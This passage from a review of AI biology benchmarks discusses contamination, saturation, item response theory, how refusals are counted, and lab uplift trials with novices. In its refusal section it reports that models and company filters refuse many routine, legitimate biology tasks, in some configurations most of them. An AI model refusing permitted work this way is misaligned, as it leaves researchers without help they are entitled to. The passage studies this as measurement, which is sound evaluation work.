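A model can also give a good answer that differs from the abstract. One question is how melatonin reduces inflammation in astrocytes, a type of brain cell. A model's answer named two of the molecules in the answer key, NF-κB and SIRT1, but Yang and colleagues present it as a failure because it gave general mechanisms instead of the study's specific results. They accept that such answers are broadly plausible. Melatonin could work in several ways, and a single study tests only some of them.

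Publication dates do not guarantee that a finding is new to the model, either. A paper often appears on bioRxiv months before a journal publishes it, so the result could already be in the model's training data. Excluding findings with an earlier preprint would fix most of this problem but would also remove many good papers.

Each set also goes out of date quickly. A model released in October 2026 may have trained on the papers from January, so it has to be tested on newer questions. Its score on those can't be compared directly with an older model's score on the January set, because one month's findings may be harder to predict than another's. To compare the models, testers have to run the old ones again on the new questions, which is expensive. Yang and colleagues cut one of their comparisons to 500 questions because GPT-5.2 cost so much to run.

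The same process could measure contamination. Testers could make one set of questions from abstracts published well before a model's training ended and another from abstracts published afterwards. If the model did much better on the older set and an older model did not, the gap would probably come from findings in the newer model's training data.

### Templates and unpublished material

Templates are an easier way to produce new questions when a program can check the answers, and LABBench2's sequence tasks already use them. A tester could put new DNA sequences into the 20 templates and compare a model's scores on the new and published versions, which should be about equally hard. A model that had memorised the published answers would do worse on the new versions.

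Putting new sequences into question templates does not stop a developer from training a model on thousands of questions from the same templates. This is a problem only if the model learns the template and not the skill. A model that can design primers for any sequence has learned something useful, but it may still fail when a scientist words the request differently. Templates also can't replace questions that depend on a particular experiment, such as why a culture died.

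For those questions, benchmark makers can use material that has never been online, as in TroubleshootingBench and some of LABBench2's protocol questions. This protection lasts only until the benchmark is public. Anyone who downloads LABBench2 now gets the unpublished protocols along with the planted errors, so a similar test for later models will need new protocols.

Each new set of questions requires scientists who are willing and allowed to share unpublished work. A company may refuse because a protocol reveals what it is developing, and academics may want to publish first. Outsiders also can't compare the test version with the original protocol, so they can't easily tell whether it contains only the error the writer planted or also one made in copying.

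## Overlap, saturation and the comparison of scores

A benchmark with sound questions that no model has memorised can still reveal little if other benchmarks already test the same skill, or if all the leading models answer nearly every question correctly. Even a large gap between two scores may come from differences in test conditions rather than in the models.

### Which skills the suites cover

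The table compares seven suites by skill, based on their makers' descriptions. "Part" means a suite has only a few tasks of that kind or includes the skill as one step in a larger task. A dash means the makers don't describe the skill as part of the suite. The BenchBench column covers both of Benchling's benchmarks.

| Skill | LABBench2 | VCT | ABC-Bench | BixBench3 | GeneBench-Pro | BenchBench | LifeSciBench |
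|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading papers | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Part |
| Reading figures or photographs | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Part |
| Working with DNA sequences and cloning | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | Part |
| Finding faults in an experiment | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Part |
| Analysing data | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Choosing the next experiment | – | Part | – | – | – | Part | Yes |
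| Weighing evidence for a decision | Part | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Operating laboratory equipment | – | – | Part | – | – | – | – |
| Recording or communicating results | – | – | – | – | – | Part | Part |

More benchmarks test molecular biology than any other field. Besides the suites in the table, the original LAB-Bench and SecureBio's MBCT test it. Genomics is also heavily tested, since most BixBench3 tasks involve measurements of gene activity. Both fields are convenient for benchmark makers because the material already exists as text or data files, and a program can often check the answer.

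Other fields get much less attention. Animal work has at most three tasks in BenchBench-Protocol. For ecology, Liu and colleagues at SecureBio point to part of DiscoveryBench, a general benchmark for data analysis. They say the main gap in their own ABC-Bench is that an agent can do nearly all of it by writing code. They list buying materials and checking that a finished piece of DNA is correct as abilities worth testing, but the benchmark has no tasks for these yet.

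Benchmarks also cover little specialised biological software. RAND's test of seven agents covered the use of only two programs in detail, EVEscape and ESM3, both of which work with proteins. SecureBio's ABLE has similar coverage.

IQuest Lab's *UBio ARCK*, a framework for combining benchmark results, says that new benchmarks often probe "isolated slices of capability". It sorts results into tracks for general ability, work as a co-scientist and biological design. Sorting existing results can reveal gaps, but filling them requires new tasks. Tasks that cover a whole project, in which a scientist spends months revising the question as experiments fail, are probably the hardest to write.

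### Measuring how much an item reveals

Item response theory is a way to tell which questions still distinguish between models. Livingston, in *Basic Concepts of Item Response Theory*, a guide from the testing organisation ETS, explains that it lets people take different questions and still receive comparable scores, because it accounts for how hard each person's questions were. In a common version, the probability that a model gets an item right is

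P = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Four-option questions need an extra term for guessing, but the formula suits tests like the VCT, on which guessing rarely works.

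The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

a²P(1 − P)

The next table shows how quickly this falls when an item is too easy, with a = 1.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information | Items needed to equal 100 well-matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | About 240 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | About 1,400 |

The same figures apply to items that are too hard. A GeneBench-Pro problem that a model fails every time provides as little information about that model as a school biology question it always gets right.

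Saturation also makes real progress look small. On items with difficulty 0, models with abilities of 1 and 2 would score 73% and 88%, a gap of 15 points. Models with abilities of 4 and 5 would score 98.2% and 99.3%. Their abilities differ by the same amount, but their scores differ by only about one point, which sampling error can easily obscure.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses a simpler measure of discrimination, the correlation between models' results on one item and their scores on all the others. One question from the older MMLU had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near zero or below it, because some models that did well on the rest of the test got them wrong. A negative correlation is a useful warning sign because a wrong answer key could produce it. The paper also finds that, in a sample of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions,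 many no longer challenge 72 models released after June 2024.

Testers can also save money by dropping uninformative items. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses 192 models' answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. It reports that 1% to 3% of the questions, or roughly 50 to 160, were enough to predict how models would do on the full set. One method is a short fixed test of questions that suit the whole range of models. Another is adaptive testing, in which a program estimates the model's ability after each answer and picks the most informative question left.

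These methods need results for each question from many different models, because estimates of difficulty and discrimination based on only a few models are unreliable. Most biology suites have published total scores for about five to 20 models. That is too few models to calibrate hundreds of questions, and total scores can't be used for calibration.

### Where recent gains have come from

Epoch AI considers two of the three most common benchmarks in companies' biological risk assessments to be largely saturated. In the August 2026 RAND study, Ellison and colleagues analyzed individual tasks from dual-use biology benchmarks, using item response theory and a classification of the tasks by meaning to identify new AI capabilities. Many of the tasks no longer separate the models, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still does. Recent gains were mostly on difficult tasks that, in theory, matter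 for real-world risks.

A nearly flat total score can hide a large change. Suppose all recent models solve the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. An older model also solves four of the other 20, and a newer one solves ten. The total rises only from 84% to 90%, but the score on the 20 tasks that still distinguish between models rises from 20% to 50%.

Gains on hard tasks don't show that models have improved at risky work in particular, though. If a model's ability rises from 2 to 3, the formula gives a gain of one point on an item with difficulty −2 and 24 points on one with difficulty 2.5, so models that improved equally at everything would still make most of their score gains on hard tasks. Hard tasks matter to a safety assessor either way, because earlier models could not help with them. But benchmark scores alone can't test the theory that these tasks are connected to actual risk.

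### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A score of 60% means different things on different tests, so several researchers have tried to convert scores to a common scale. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* compares 27 models, released between November 2022 and April 2025, on eight biology benchmarks with ten runs of each. It uses the experts' score as a reference point:

(model's accuracy − experts' accuracy) / (1 − experts' accuracy)

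On this scale, 0 is expert level and 1 is a perfect score. For o3's result on the VCT, the formula gives (0.438 − 0.221)/(1 − 0.221), or about 0.28. According to the same study, the biology part of MMLU, WMDP-Bio and PubMedQA showed signs of saturation by spring 2025.

The weakness of this scale is that it depends on the human baseline. A model that scores 60% gets 0.5 if the experts scored 20%, but only 0.2 if they scored 50%. Many human evaluators skipped LAB-Bench's cloning questions, so the scale would make models look better than they are on those questions.

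SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index doesn't need a human baseline. It is part of SecureBio's public dashboard, which the organization says covers more than three years of models and over a dozen measures. Good Ventures' *SecureBio — AI Biological Capabilities Dashboard* (2025) records a grant of $18,550 for the dashboard.

The index uses the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI progress. The method applies the idea behind item response theory to whole benchmarks. It assigns each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and each model an ability, by fitting these values to all the known scores. A 2023 model that was never tested on ABC-Bench can then be placed on the same scale as a 2026 model for which MMLU was no longer worth running, as long as enough other models link the two benchmarks.

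An index of this kind can keep rising after individual tests saturate, which makes it better than any single benchmark for following progress over years. But readers can learn little from it about what a model can do, because no particular task corresponds to a given value. It also depends on which tests are included. If most of them are about virology, a model that improves only at cloning will see its score barely change. Giving each model a single number makes sense only if the benchmarks largely measure the same thing.

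### One general ability or several skills

There is some evidence that scores on different biology benchmarks rise together. Cai describes an early version of a dashboard with one line for each biology benchmark, all of them rising. Persaud and colleagues found that models' scores on RAND's biology test correlated with their general reasoning ability.

Benchmark scores that rise together are weak evidence of a single ability. If cloning and literature search were unrelated skills, but scores on both rose by ten points a year, the scores would still correlate strongly across models from different years. Comparing models of about the same age is fairer.

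ABC-Bench and BenchBench-Cloning each tested eight models on more than one task. On ABC-Bench, the correlation between scores on fragment design and the robot task is about −0.15, so models that did well on one did not tend to do well on the other. On BenchBench-Cloning, the correlation between writing protocols and designing constructs is about 0.62, although Claude Mythos 5.1 scored above average on protocols and lowest on constructs. With only eight models, both correlations are very imprecise, with 95% ranges of roughly −0.8 to 0.6 for ABC-Bench and −0.2 to 0.9 for BenchBench-Cloning. Some ABC-Bench scores are also close to the maximum, which leaves little variation to correlate.

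Gemini 3.8 Flash's very different ranks on LABBench2 and BenchBench-Cloning point the same way, although different groups ran the tests.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) sets out a stricter method and applies it to 56 AI benchmarks. If two benchmarks are both meant to measure troubleshooting, for example, their results should agree more with each other than with results from tests of something else. The method fits a single hidden ability to both benchmarks and checks whether this predicts the answers to individual questions better. If so, the benchmarks probably share a skill; otherwise, at least one of them may have a misleading label. Applying this method to the VCT, ProtocolQA2 and BenchBench-Protocol would show whether they measure the same troubleshooting skill.

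On present evidence, general ability probably explains most of the difference between a model from 2023 and one from 2026, while particular skills matter more for choosing among the current leading models. A government can therefore reasonably use an index to follow progress over several years, but a laboratory that wants help with cloning should look at cloning scores.

### When the same benchmark gives different scores

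Two scores on the same benchmark can also differ because the testers made different choices. The table shows how much some of these choices changed scores in the studies described earlier.

| What the testers changed | Example | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The harness | Claude Opus 4.5 on SpatialBench | 23 points |
| Tools and reasoning effort together | Five models on LABBench2 | 15 to 26 points |
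| Whether refusals count as failures | Claude Opus 5 on BioSecBench-Function | 8 points |
| The model used as judge | Nine models on part of BenchBench-Protocol | 6 points on average |

The gaps between leading models are often much smaller. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), a leaderboard for bioinformatics investigations, gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 a score of 81.11% on 5 November 2026, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.63% and GPT-6 Astra with 79.26%. These percentages are consistent with 219, 215 and 214 correct answers out of 270. The top two models differed far more in price than in accuracy, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 costing $2.95 per test and GPT-6.1 Sol $0.37.

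Equal reasoning effort is hard to define across models. On ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues gave each model the highest setting its developer supported. For Claude Sonnet 4, this was a limit of 16,000 tokens (pieces of text) for reasoning, while newer models had settings called "high", "xhigh" or "max". This is a sensible way to measure each model's best performance, but the models didn't get the same amount of time or computing power. A user on a lower setting may get much worse results.

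Developers don't always report these choices. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for describing chemical and biological tests. Each report included useful details that the others left out. Two of the developers had used an early variant of the VCT with slightly different questions, so scores labeled "VCT" do not necessarily come from the same test.

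### Two ways to count refusals

Suppose a tester gives an agent a task ten times, and the agent refuses nine times and succeeds once. Its score is 10% if refusals count as failures and 100% if the tester leaves them out.

ABC-Bench leaves refusals out of its scores. Liu and colleagues mark a result with an asterisk when the model refused at least half of the samples, and give no score when it refused 90% or more. They would therefore not report the 100% in this example. Withholding the score is a good rule, because one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%.

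Whether to count refusals as failures depends on what the score is for. A scientist who wants to use the model as it is now should count them as failures, because a refused task doesn't help her. A safety assessor may prefer to exclude refused tasks from the score, because someone could find a way around the refusals or the developer could remove them.

Neither figure shows what the model would have scored if it had answered everything. If a model refuses a share r of the items and gets a share s of the others right, that score must be between

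(1 − r)s and (1 − r)s + r

A model that refuses 35% of the items and gets 70% of the rest right would score between about 46% and 81% if it answered every item. The usual corrected score, 70%, assumes that the refused items were as easy for the model as the ones it answered. Models tend to refuse the items that look most hazardous, and those could be harder or easier than average.

Testers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Liu and colleagues treat a sample as refused if the developer's system returns a refusal error or if the agent never submits an answer. An agent that got stuck could therefore be recorded as having refused, which would raise its corrected score.

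### How often models refuse legitimate work

LatchBio and another company, American Wetware, built BioSecBench-Refusal to measure refusals directly. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional "red-team" tasks. In one routine task, the agent has to design short proteins that bind to a snake toxin, as researchers might for an antivenom. The red-team tasks hide a hazard that becomes apparent only when the agent examines the attached data.

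*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 16 model-harness combinations, three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the red-team tasks. Anthropic's Opus models refused most often on both sets of tasks.

Differences this large can reverse a ranking. If refusals count as failures, a model that refuses 74% of tasks and gets 90% of the others right scores 23%, while a weaker model that refuses 7% and gets half of the others right scores about 47%. Long tasks make the problem worse because a single refusal can end the attempt. If an agent had a 2% chance of refusing at each of 30 steps, it would fail to finish about 45% of the time.

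Most refusals came from filters that the companies run separately from the model. The filters blocked 40% of GPT-5.5's routine tasks, while the model refused 4%. A benchmark score can therefore reflect a company's filter as much as its model, and the same model may score very differently when tested without the filter.

Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react mainly to words such as "pathogen". They cite a correlation of 0.91 between configurations' refusal rates on routine tasks and on red-team tasks. This is weak support, because a company with a stricter threshold would refuse more of both even if its filter responded to the biology itself. The stronger evidence is that nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than tasks with a hidden hazard.

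LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* doesn't claim that a model should accept every routine task. It treats the refusal rate as a measure of strictness, which each developer may set differently. LatchBio has a stake in the result because its customers use AI for biology, and the paper quotes one of its own senior researchers, Patrick Boyle, on his daily "frustration" with AI models. Only two of the 107 tasks are public, so outsiders can't judge whether the rest are as routine as LatchBio says.

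*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider range of refusal rates, from 0.1%, or about one answer in 705, to 94.6%. It gave 19 models the same 141 requests about protein design, five times each. The requests come in sets of three that differ mainly in the target protein, which may be an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous microbe or a toxin. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models had the same stated reason, which also suggests a standard filter rather than a judgement about each request.

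On the riskiest requests, half of the 18 leading models often gave a cautious answer with some useful content, rather than refusing or helping fully. A capability test would usually mark such an answer wrong, and no correction for refusals would catch it, so the test would underestimate the capability of a model that withheld information.

The wording of the harness matters here too. Weidener and colleagues tested five of the models on 36 of the requests, varying the general instructions that came first. Refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three. Two testers could therefore get very different scores from the same model on the same questions if one used a different opening sentence.

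Companies also change their filters without releasing a new model. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, a test of how models handle risky and harmless biology requests, scores for some models changed from one day to the next. A score may therefore be impossible to reproduce a month later, so testers comparing a new model with an older one should run both at the same time.

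## Whether scores predict work in the laboratory

Even a score that other testers can reproduce only describes answers. Many readers infer from a high score that a model could do the laboratory work, or could help anyone who asks to do it. But suppose a model correctly explains why a plate has no bacterial colonies. Someone still has to produce a plate that does, which also depends on:

- **Asking the right question.** A benchmark item includes the details that matter, such as a second plate without antibiotic that also stayed empty. A beginner might only write that nothing grew.
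- **Recognising a wrong answer.** If the model recommends heating the bacteria to 72 °C, a biologist will notice the mistake and a beginner may follow the advice.
- **Handling materials.** The person has to measure tiny volumes accurately and keep stray microbes out.
- **Persisting through failure.** A sound protocol can fail several times before it works.

Suppose a model gives the right advice 90% of the time, and its user has a 70% chance of managing each of these four steps. The experiment will work about 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or 22%, of the time. A perfect model would raise this only to 24%. However, a model can also help with the steps, for example by asking for missing details or looking at a photograph, so the real effect has to be measured in studies of people using models.

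Even strong models have trouble choosing the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a test by the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench, gave agents a laboratory's records up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The best agent met 40.8% of the grading criteria. Agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The test had only 20 tasks, each run once, so the scores are imprecise. The criteria also reflect what one laboratory decided.

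### Novices with models on eight benchmarks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. The novices' score of 28% on the VCT comes from this study. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, each with either models or only the internet. The models were from mid-2025 and included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

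Across the eight benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer. Accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times as high. The table gives some of the individual comparisons.

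| Test | Novices with models | Compared with | Score of comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | Novices with internet only | 5.1% |
| HPCT | 41.3% | Novices with internet only | 10.4% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 77.8% | Novices with internet only | 16.7% |
| Long virology design task | 53.4% | Novices with internet only | 58.2% |
| VCT | 27.7% | Experts | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 41.3% | Experts | 31.0% |
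| MBCT | 25.3% | Experts | 32.5% |
| MBCT | 25.3% | Models alone | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | Models alone | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone | 21.1% |

The gain over the internet alone is large, but the comparison with experts favors the novices. They had up to an hour and a half for each question on the VCT, HPCT and MBCT, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes.

Models gave no clear benefit on the long virology task, for which both groups received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues think that providing the paper made the task a test of reading rather than of finding information. If so, much of the benefit on other tasks may have come from models finding information that the novices could then have used on their own. But the testers also accidentally omitted a required part of the prompt for this task, so the result is weak evidence either way.

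### Why novices did worse than the models they used

On most of the benchmarks, the novices would have scored higher by submitting a good model's answer unchanged. The clearest exception is Humanity's Last Exam, but that result is uncertain. The study used only 18 of its questions, and five right answers would give the score of 27.8%. A few participants also found questions from the exam online, so the testers stopped collecting data on it early.

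Novices lost some of the models' accuracy by changing or rejecting correct answers. Of the novices with models, 83.1% tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking helps only if the person can tell a right answer from a wrong one. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without.

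Under the MBCT's strict scoring, even small changes to a model's answers can greatly reduce the score. If each question had six statements and a novice overruled the model on one statement in ten, at random, only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the model's fully correct answers would remain correct. A model that scored 49.2% by itself would then contribute about 26%, close to the novices' actual 25.3%. Other explanations are possible, such as badly worded prompts or the choice of a weaker model.

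Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring makes sense on a test where models are usually more accurate than the user. It is riskier in a laboratory, because a beginner who follows one wrong instruction may lose a week's work and not know which instruction was wrong.

### A randomised trial in the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested novices in the laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from the same generation as those in Zhang and colleagues' study, and the developers'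 safety filters were off.

Participants learned to measure small volumes, then worked on growing human cells, assembling plasmids, producing a virus used in gene therapy and measuring RNA. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The trial therefore tested all four steps that a benchmark score leaves out, although it did not require people to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

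The main outcome was completing the core sequence of cell culture, plasmid assembly and virus production, which four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) did. Hong and colleagues estimated the ratio of these success rates at 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

After the trial, they also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allows for differences between people and tasks. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The two intervals have the same upper limit by coincidence.

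### Why the trial leaves the question open

Nine successes among 153 people are too few to reveal a moderate effect. If one more person in the group with models had succeeded, both groups would have had five successes. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed a useful effect of that size.

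The estimate of 1.42 is more precise because it uses more of the data, but its interval still includes 1, which would mean no effect. The interval is compatible with models making success about a quarter less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues put the probability of some benefit at 85.5% and consider an average gain of more than 2.6 times unlikely. That upper limit applies only to these models and beginners, and it depends on an analysis the researchers chose after seeing how few people had finished.

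Other results also suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the group with models finished about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with models than without. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the steps are sequential, so someone who starts well is counted again at each later step.

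The predictions for the trial directly test the inference from scores to laboratory ability. Experts and experienced forecasters expected 27% of people with models to finish the core sequence, and 12% of those without. They were far too optimistic about both groups, which suggests they underestimated how hard the work is for any beginner. They also expected models to roughly double the success rate, which the trial is too small to rule out.

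The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that respondents' estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they learned the outcome and saw one another's forecasts.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

Many readers took the trial as proof that beginners lack tacit knowledge, which text can't easily supply. This view has some support, since both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like. Participants may also have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, but neither uploading more images nor using the models more predicted success in cell culture.

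However, the models also gave bad advice on parts of the work that need no manual skill. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the plasmid task using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable way to join them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones:

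- 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt.
- 4 used the right pieces but the wrong method.
- 29 used the right pieces and method, and 12 of them succeeded.

The success rate among people who had a workable plan was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% from the original count. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have made the plasmids instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been more careful at the bench.

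The trial's organisers chose the models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA, the VCT and cloning scenarios, but the models still recommended the wrong DNA to people who needed a complete plan. Novices with models did much better on ABC-Bench's fragment-design task, but that task specifies the assembly method and asks for a defined output.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poor prompts. They expect future trials to find a larger benefit. That expectation is reasonable, but better answers to old questions don't show how many more people would succeed in the laboratory. The researchers are from SecureBio and RAND, which also build biology benchmarks.

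### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

The results of a much smaller study are consistent with the more hopeful parts of the Active Site trial. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Their task was to put a supplied plasmid into bacteria and get the bacteria to make proinsulin, the protein from which the body makes insulin.

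| Result | With ChatGPT | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Protein confirmed by laboratory analysis | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If ChatGPT made no difference, its users would have a first-attempt lead at least this large about 26% of the time by chance. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the final results don't show what either group could have done without that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues call this a pilot study and don't claim statistical significance.

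Their observations are more informative than the counts. In early tests with a version of ChatGPT that could use video and speech, the model often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced scientist would ignore this, but it confused beginners. The version in the main study didn't seem to have this problem, although people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using large laboratory studies to find where people need help, then building benchmarks around those points.

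### DNA assembly with a robot

A robot can do some of the handling that beginners find difficult. For ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write scripts for a robot that joined DNA by Gibson assembly. They gave the model the kit's instructions, webcam photographs of the robot's deck, the locations of the materials and the DNA concentrations. The model had to calculate the volumes itself.

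Most of the errors that a human assistant passed back to the model involved the exact names of plates or the commands for the robot's gripper, and the model consistently fixed them after seeing the error message once. Sequencing confirmed that all three assemblies had worked. But with only three attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 29%, and all three used the same kind of kit.

The kit made the biology much easier. It came with a ready-made mixture of enzymes and a piece of DNA for use as a positive control, to show that the reaction works. The experiments therefore did not test whether the model could design suitable DNA, choose the reagents or deal with a poor sample. The assistant also told the model what was in each well, so the runs did not test whether it could notice a mislabelled tube.

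Software errors are also easier to fix than most laboratory failures. An error message often identifies the faulty command, while an empty plate could have many causes. These experiments are good evidence that a model can turn clear instructions into working robot code, but they don't show that it could fix an experiment that ran without errors and produced nothing.

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a larger project with a similar division of labour, in which people chose the problem and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details, and robots did the experiments. GPT-5 helped to design more than 36,000 experiments for a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks. The cost of making a test protein fell to $422 per gram, from an earlier record of $698. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools,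 but they improved the DNA and cell extract at the same time. The project had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the saving was due to the model.

### The trials that are missing

There appears to be no published randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models, or of any model used by experienced biologists. Both gaps matter because newer models give better answers, and experienced biologists are more likely to ask good questions and reject bad advice, though they may also need less help. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

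A member of the Active Site trial's team explained why such trials are rare in reflections published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems (METR, 2026). AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and several new models came out while the trial was running. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and success is harder to define for original research than for an established protocol. Cost is less of an obstacle than it seems, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

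New benchmarks can cover some of the missing steps more cheaply. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments. These tasks are closer to bench work than reading polished figures from papers is, but a person still has to run the experiment.

To test whether scores predict usefulness, researchers would have to give different groups models with different scores and compare the groups' laboratory results. In the Active Site trial, people could choose among many models, so the results can't show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more. The groups would also have to be much larger than in that trial. If 6.6% of people succeed without help, a trial with the same kind of statistical test would need more than 300 people in each group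 for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. With easier tasks or participants who had some training, more people would succeed and the groups could be smaller.
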